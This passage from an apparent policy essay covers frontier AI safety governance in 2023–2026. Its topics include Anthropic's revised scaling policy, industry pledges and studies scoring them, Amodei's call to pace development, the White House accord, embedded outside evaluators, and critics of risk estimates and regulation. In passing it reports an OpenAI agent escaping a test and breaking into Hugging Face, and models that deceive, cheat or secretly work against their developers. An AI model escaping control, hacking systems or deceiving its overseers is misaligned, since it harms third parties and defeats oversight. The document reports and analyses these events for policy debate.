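- It has built or is about to build a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
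- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not promise to. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match for about what the competitor spent or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

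In exchange, the company took on new duties to inform the public. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers some models that only its staff can use and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that it grades itself on but does not promise to meet. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its rewards programme combined. It reported meeting that goal in October, almost three months early.

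Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the policy's rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The second point slightly overstates what the original allowed. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version permitted this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic's second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

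Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but later decided it was probably better than the alternatives. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. If it had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had a motive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards. But a pause would have warned governments much more strongly than a report in which Anthropic calls the risk high and defends the release. Williams and Freund also worry that competitors will copy the weaker promises and leave out the new reports.

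Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argues that people had relied on the earlier promises and that breaking them makes future agreements between laboratories and governments harder. This harm is real even if Anthropic's reasoning was correct, because a promise to hold back is useful to others mainly when they can plan around it, and they will rely less on the next one. A company spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*) that Anthropic had said from the beginning that it would need to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy".

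Under the new arrangement, METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's first Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Readers learned from the review about a weakness that Anthropic might not have pointed out itself, but the policy does not make a release depend on the reviewer's agreement.

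### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Governments have also asked companies to make promises jointly. The Biden administration secured the first major set in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments fall into three groups:

- Before release, companies would have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, and would share information about risks with governments and each other.
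- They would protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws.
- They would help people recognise AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations covered the same issues. The July wording applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover a developer's new model if it only matched its rivals'. In September the White House changed the wording to compare new models with each company's own best model. The commitments outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, but neither administration set up a way to check whether companies were keeping them.

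In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the main American developers and firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments turned a practice of three companies into an international norm. Anthropic signed them, but the third version of its policy is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy such models.

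### What two studies found

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments in the 2023 pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places.

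Protection of model weights was by far the worst area, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

A company could score low without breaking its word, because the signatories had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments and may have good reason to keep quiet about their security. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. A high score is limited evidence that a pledge worked, because the study cannot show whether the company would have done the same without it. The study most firmly supports the conclusion that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

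Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) instead assessed the quality of the promises in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The team, at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its decisions. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

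All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as a pause, without specifying who would decide. Several measured their risk relative to their competitors', which would allow standards to fall across the industry. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

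The scores are low partly because frontier AI companies, which have had a few years to develop their methods, were measured against aviation, which has had decades. The assessment also involved judgement and covered only what companies wrote, so a company could have excellent unwritten practices or follow none of its written ones. But the comparison between companies does not depend on aviation. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and each of those practices was evidently feasible for at least one developer.

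The two studies also show why a compliance figure can mislead. Scoring compliance alone would reward companies for promising less, since a company can keep every promise in a vague framework but risks public failure with an ambitious one.

### Enforcing the frameworks through law

Supporters of voluntary measures hope that statutes will make the best promises legally binding. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine also gives the company a reason to promise less in that framework.

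Anthropic now meets its legal obligations mainly through a Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. There are defensible reasons for this, since laws in different places define catastrophic risk differently, and a single document covering them all would become unwieldy. But in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that the compliance document is weaker and contains nothing binding about models that the company uses only internally. If he is right, the state can enforce the weaker commitments while the public hears mostly about the Responsible Scaling Policy. Legislators could prevent this by setting a minimum standard for the enforceable document, but that would go beyond requiring transparency.

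### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that safeguards alone were not enough, and that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. No one was hurt, but he feared that within six to twelve months, equally misaligned and more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

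Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can now learn from them. He believes that even an extra year or two, if companies used it well, would greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

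His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
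3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. The step makes a later slowdown checkable, though it does not slow anything down itself. Checking matters because no company will hold back for long if it suspects that its rivals are cheating.

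The Indian Express collected the reactions. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, called the evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also thought companies could begin without new legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk and Hassabis agreed too. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of organisations to control the process.

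David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, objected that nothing prevented these companies from slowing down voluntarily. Demanding regulation as the price of restraint, he wrote, would "look like blackmail". He is right that each company is free to stop, but he does not address Amodei's concern that a company stopping alone may only change who builds the dangerous system. Sacks's argument works better against companies that refuse even inexpensive precautions until a law requires them of everyone.

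Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". He argued that dominant companies were asking to set aside competition rules so that they could write the standards for everyone else. Cohere competes with those companies and has the lowest-scoring framework in SaferAI's assessment, but his point does not depend on his motives. Competition law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to limit their output, because such agreements normally harm customers. A public body would need to check that an agreement on pace served safety and not profits. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), plaintiffs have already sued the companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

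Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argued that a few laboratories working in private would not solve safety, and said his company had asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had not yet responded to the essay, but a few days earlier he had suggested that AI companies were stressing security dangers to sell security products.

### The White House accord of September 2026

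On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The text of the agreement fills a single page. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that companies agreed to set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
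2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duty or penalty. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law "over time".

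The accord improves on the 2023 pledges in one respect, by including a way to check compliance. SaferAI found that independent oversight was largely missing from companies' frameworks, and the accord's third and fourth layers would supply it. But the accord has no thresholds and no list of required safeguards, so an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if they are too weak for the model. Several signatories were already taking some of the steps in the accord. Six companies signed it, compared with 15 for the 2023 pledges, and Microsoft and Amazon did not.

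Reactions differed mostly over what should follow the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought that it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories and the White House also disagreed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

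### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The promise to admit evaluators is the easiest of the September pledges to check, because it named a specific kind of access. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Anthropic also funds Accenture's evaluation work directly. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

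Anthropic made a much stronger appointment next. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR will publish its own findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic may request cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts are justified. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's permission to publish.

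OpenAI's arrangements came later and are narrower. On November 16 it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

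Mowshowitz welcomes this work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argues it falls well short of what Altman promised. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain staff and will leave after a few months. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and as its way of meeting the White House accord. It says it must balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that nobody has yet standardised such arrangements.

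OpenAI may well be keeping the accord while falling short of Altman's pledge, because the accord requires only an independent evaluator and he had promised access like an employee's. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those supervisors work for an authority that can punish the bank. Even in the best version of this arrangement, METR can only publish what it finds, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

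### The race to the top under competitive pressure

Frameworks, biological weapons filters and now evaluators have spread from one company to others, so the race to the top is at least partly real. But companies have copied the idea of a framework more readily than its demanding parts. If they really competed on safety, each would have a reason to adopt its rivals' best practices, and typical scores in SaferAI's assessment would be much closer to 54% than to 18%. That assessment dates from 2025, when most frameworks were new, and later frameworks could be better.

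Cost explains much of the pattern. Anthropic reports that it could implement ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost, but RAND has concluded that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. A long pause could be even more expensive, because a developer may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals. The benefits of a good reputation for safety can justify a filter that blocks a few requests, but they are unlikely to justify giving up the lead.

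Companies do sometimes make real sacrifices. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks after its agents behaved in unintended ways, and in September its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold. The day before the accord, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. When Calvin listed Anthropic's purchases of computing power, its weaker policy and other signs of racing, Amodei responded with examples that included delaying the release of Claude Mythos, filtering biological questions aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were significant sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them.

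However, most of these decisions delayed one product or gave up particular customers without slowing the company's overall progress. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The report covered the period in which Amodei called for a slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) records that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the company's heavy cuts to the published version because explaining what drove the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a fair reason, but the cuts leave readers unable to check the findings that matter most for the risk.

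Anthropic had committed to admitting evaluators and expected a slowdown to come from coordination, so Amodei did not break a promise here. But its rivals can reason the same way. Calvin quotes a comment from Anthropic after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". If every leading developer believes this, each will try to stay ahead and none will slow down first.

The automated research threshold soon tested the new policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, shortly before selling shares to the public, it amended its prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*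 (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Under the second version of the policy, Anthropic would have had to show adequate safeguards or hold back, unless it used the exception for competitors. Under the third version, neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay seems to apply. The company can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor is close, since Amodei wrote in September that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry. It also can't easily show that all its competitors have the risk under control, because several of them have disclosed that their models got into outside systems. The policy still calls for more safety research, closer monitoring of internal work and regular reports. It also requires an outside review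 if a model itself crosses the threshold and the company heavily redacts its report, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, requests a review.

Anthropic disclosed the result promptly, which counts in favour of its claim that the old policy discouraged such admissions. Its stock market listing adds some pressure to be truthful, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. But they cannot force the company to hold a model back by suing, and many would object if it did. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

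In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from American sentencing tools to European law, and finds that voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design. He includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice. His ratings are one person's judgement, but Anthropic gave the same weakness as its reason for dropping the pause commitment.

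Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September and accused it of racing towards superintelligence, thinks only political action will slow developers down. Amodei is more hopeful about what companies can do, but a company acting alone can take only the first of his three steps.

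## The objection that the stakes are too uncertain or exaggerated

Supporters of binding rules, transparency laws and voluntary pledges all argue for acting early because AI could have very large effects. Some critics reply that nobody can tell how large the danger is. Others expect AI to change society slowly enough for people to adapt, or suspect companies of stressing the stakes because they benefit financially. These criticisms support different policies, and some people who accuse the companies of self-interest want stricter regulation than the companies have asked for.

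### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists whom Tokson was answering, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no one has a sound way to estimate the risk of extinction, though they do not claim that it is zero. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everybody would ask for their evidence. Forecasters of AI risk should have to provide evidence too, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that each of the three ways of doing so fails.

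One way to estimate a risk is induction, or reasoning from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as the reference class. Choosing the class takes judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to estimate this way. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, and forecasters had to use a broader class, such as failed negotiations. Extinction caused by AI is even less like anything on record. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

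A forecaster without past cases might calculate the risk from a theory. Scientists can partly do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can model how the frequency falls as the energy rises, and can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments behave, and nobody has a comparable theory of those. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs as much as the brain. Even if they are right, their estimate doesn't help calculate the risk of losing control of AI.

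That leaves subjective judgement as the basis for estimating the risk. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and practised forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but a high estimate from the experts was still at least 100 times a low one from the forecasters. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

It might seem sensible to trust whoever has been right most often before. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this does not work for rare disasters. Imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The rival would put a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times too high. Call the rival's floor ε, so that ε = 0.01, and let the true probabilities be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events. On those, the better forecaster gains about ε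 under the logarithmic score, a standard rule that rewards people for giving high probabilities to what then happens. The average advantage over all events is therefore about ε², or 0.0001. The effect of luck on an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, *N*, so the advantage shows up only when

1/√*N* < ε², or *N* > 1/ε⁴ = 100 million.

This assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, but they would still need roughly 100,000 questions. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for underestimating has no limit, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens can never recover. Forecasters who are unsure therefore have a reason to report the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to become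 AI safety researchers or forecasters, which would raise the average estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor connect this to the principle that a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is restricting the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify. They argue that people who would lose those models deserve a better justification than a forecaster's guess. They still want governments to act, but only through policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

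### Deciding without a reliable number

Two months later, Tokson replied that people can estimate the familiar parts of the risk and multiply them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already considered some of the same precedents, including extinct animals, and rejected them. The two sides agree on the facts. Computers beat people at chess, but it is hard to say whether that makes 10% a more reasonable estimate than 1% for the chance of a machine that outdoes people at everything.

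Tokson also objects that the principle about freedom would invalidate many existing laws if taken seriously. He is right if the principle is read strictly, because reasonable people reject the grounds for many environmental and drug laws. The principle also depends on who has to justify themselves. A government that allows the release of a dangerous model is also acting on a controversial belief, that the model is safe enough, and the people exposed to the danger have not agreed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a developer, but someone who regards the release as a risk imposed on the public would put it on the developer.

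A reader commenting on the essay made the simpler point that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why a policy must be useful if the risk is negligible but need not be useful if it is high. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably suggest a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

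Even very unreliable estimates can be good enough for some decisions. Suppose informed people put the chance of a catastrophe anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. If a reporting duty is justified at any probability above 0.01%, all of them should support it despite their disagreement. But if a licensing system is justified only above 2%, the decision depends on whose estimate is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is serious. Their objection is therefore much stronger against burdensome restrictions than against light precautions, which is roughly how they use it themselves. It also has little force against rules on cyberattacks, since models have already found real vulnerabilities.

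In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk and that experts mostly guess, but recommends that policymakers use other tools for handling uncertainty instead of asking only for probabilities.

In later work, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would remove little of the uncertainty.

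The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, rejects the distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It points out that skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of death from nuclear war, and that in early March 2020 some commentators thought a global pandemic too speculative to worry about because it required several unproven assumptions. The pandemic comparison is a good argument against waiting for proof. But people in 2020 had better grounds for alarm than forecasters of an AI takeover have, because there had been many earlier pandemics and anyone could see the number of cases rising.

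### "AI as normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor also give their own account of how AI will develop in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and accept that AI may matter as much as those did, but they expect its effects to take decades and people to stay in control of it. They think drastic measures would be a mistake because these would worsen ordinary problems such as inequality.

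"AI as Normal Technology" divides technological change into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to use them well. Different things limit the speed of each stage. A developer can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to test it, retrain staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. This caution is often justified. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

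The number of people who have tried AI can therefore overstate how much people use it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

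The AI Futures Project responds that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Doctors did not wait for their hospitals to buy an approved system. In one study, 76% had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model works. If most of the danger comes from inside AI companies, slow adoption by hospitals gives society little extra time.

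Software development is the best test so far, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. Narayanan wrote in a September 2026 post that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Yet these companies still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are much better off. This supports his view of the economy but is less reassuring about safety, because an attacker can do a lot of damage with a tool that raises productivity only moderately.

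### Resilience instead of restriction

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who shared their view of the labour market but thought AI dangerous enough for the government to limit what companies sell. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they agree that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They argue that the risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares.

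They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it has three features:

- It restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm, particularly when a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

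The more of these features an intervention has, the better its justification must be. By this standard, the FRONTIER Act is less extraordinary than an executive order with the same content, because Congress would have to pass it and courts could review the government's decisions. Transparency laws hardly limit anyone's freedom, and Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency and auditing among the policies that people on both sides support.

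Kapoor and Narayanan think that to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, a government would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, because the main techniques are widely known and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. They challenge supporters of restrictions to specify where they would stop. They also recall that the US government once imposed export controls on encryption software because it might help criminals, but later gave most of them up, and encryption went on to make online banking possible.

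Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, companies improved their operating systems, repaired flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them, and nobody restricted access to computers. Automated tools for finding flaws far outperformed unaided humans and were free to everyone, but defenders gained most because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend such help to schools, hospitals and power grids. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, which would also protect people from attackers who do not use AI.

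The proposal is sensible, but it does not rule out limits on developers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers brought down major websites before defences improved, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. If open models catch up in a few months, the restriction still gives hospitals the time they need to repair their systems. Resilience also requires Congress to fund the work and agencies to coordinate it, which Kapoor and Narayanan say the federal government does badly. An order to one company is cruder, but officials are more likely to manage it.

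Resilience helps less against loss of control, because people can recover only if they can still act. Here Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that keeping control of AI does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which is evidence that keeping control is harder than they suggest. They could fairly reply that better security might have stopped the agent without any new science.

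### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework but become more explicit about what could overturn it. In the 2025 guide, they explained that they rarely discussed recursive self-improvement because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence. In their view, better design cannot remove obstacles outside the laboratory, such as slow institutions. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, but added that he was not very worried about it.

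In his September post, Narayanan went further and argued that people stay in control of AI research because they still do the work between the tasks they hand over, and that a fully closed loop could end this control. He called that loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than compute thresholds. He still forecasts that change will take decades, and he is a critic of limits on AI development, but he has now identified one kind of development that governments might reasonably regulate.

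METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, bears directly on Narayanan's condition. One reason to doubt the finding is that Anthropic made cuts to the published version. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports another reason: Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find each unit of AI progress costing more than the last. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. The doubling happened under human direction, so it isn't the closed loop that Narayanan described, but one would expect to see such a doubling on the way to one. The OpenAI writer thinks that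 fears of a closed loop have become extreme, but also supports laws to keep humans in control of AI development.

Other readers question whether the framework supports the policies it recommends. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online law journal, interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that new safety laws would be premature because they would target the wrong problems. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that a technology can have gradual effects and still differ from every earlier one. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that continuous change can still be dangerously fast, just as the side of Mount Everest is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

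### The charge of self-interest

Other critics distrust the people giving the warnings. Fisher and Severini record that in 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed some of them as "self-interested opportunists", chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said that some large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Ng and LeCun had wider reasons for supporting open research, but Meta also had a commercial interest in it, since it was giving its models away.

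Warnings can also help sell a product. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom and notes that METR's report on Anthropic came out shortly before the company sold shares to the public. The same claim of accelerating progress can give investors a reason to buy and regulators a reason to intervene.

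The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf claims that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, which already does the testing and auditing he wants governments to require of everyone.

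Karpf is particularly doubtful about evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator with the same skills who works in the same office for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that less skilled evaluators will be outmatched. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

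Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had proposed in June that the government be able to block unsafe models. But Karpf wants public authorities to write and enforce the rules, so his argument does not lead to less regulation. Andreessen and Ng, by contrast, were attacking rules they thought would entrench the largest companies.

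### What capture would look like

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *AI regulation is unsafe* attributes capture to incentives that lead governments to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. A few AI developers could each gain billions of dollars from a favourable rule, so they have good reason to pay for lobbyists, while each customer would lose too little to lobby against it.

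Rules with fixed costs are especially useful to a large company. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion and 20% for one with revenue of $50 million. Companies using safety arguments to exclude rivals would therefore ask for expensive requirements with few exemptions. They would also recommend standards they already meet and resist measures that might hurt them, such as wider legal liability.

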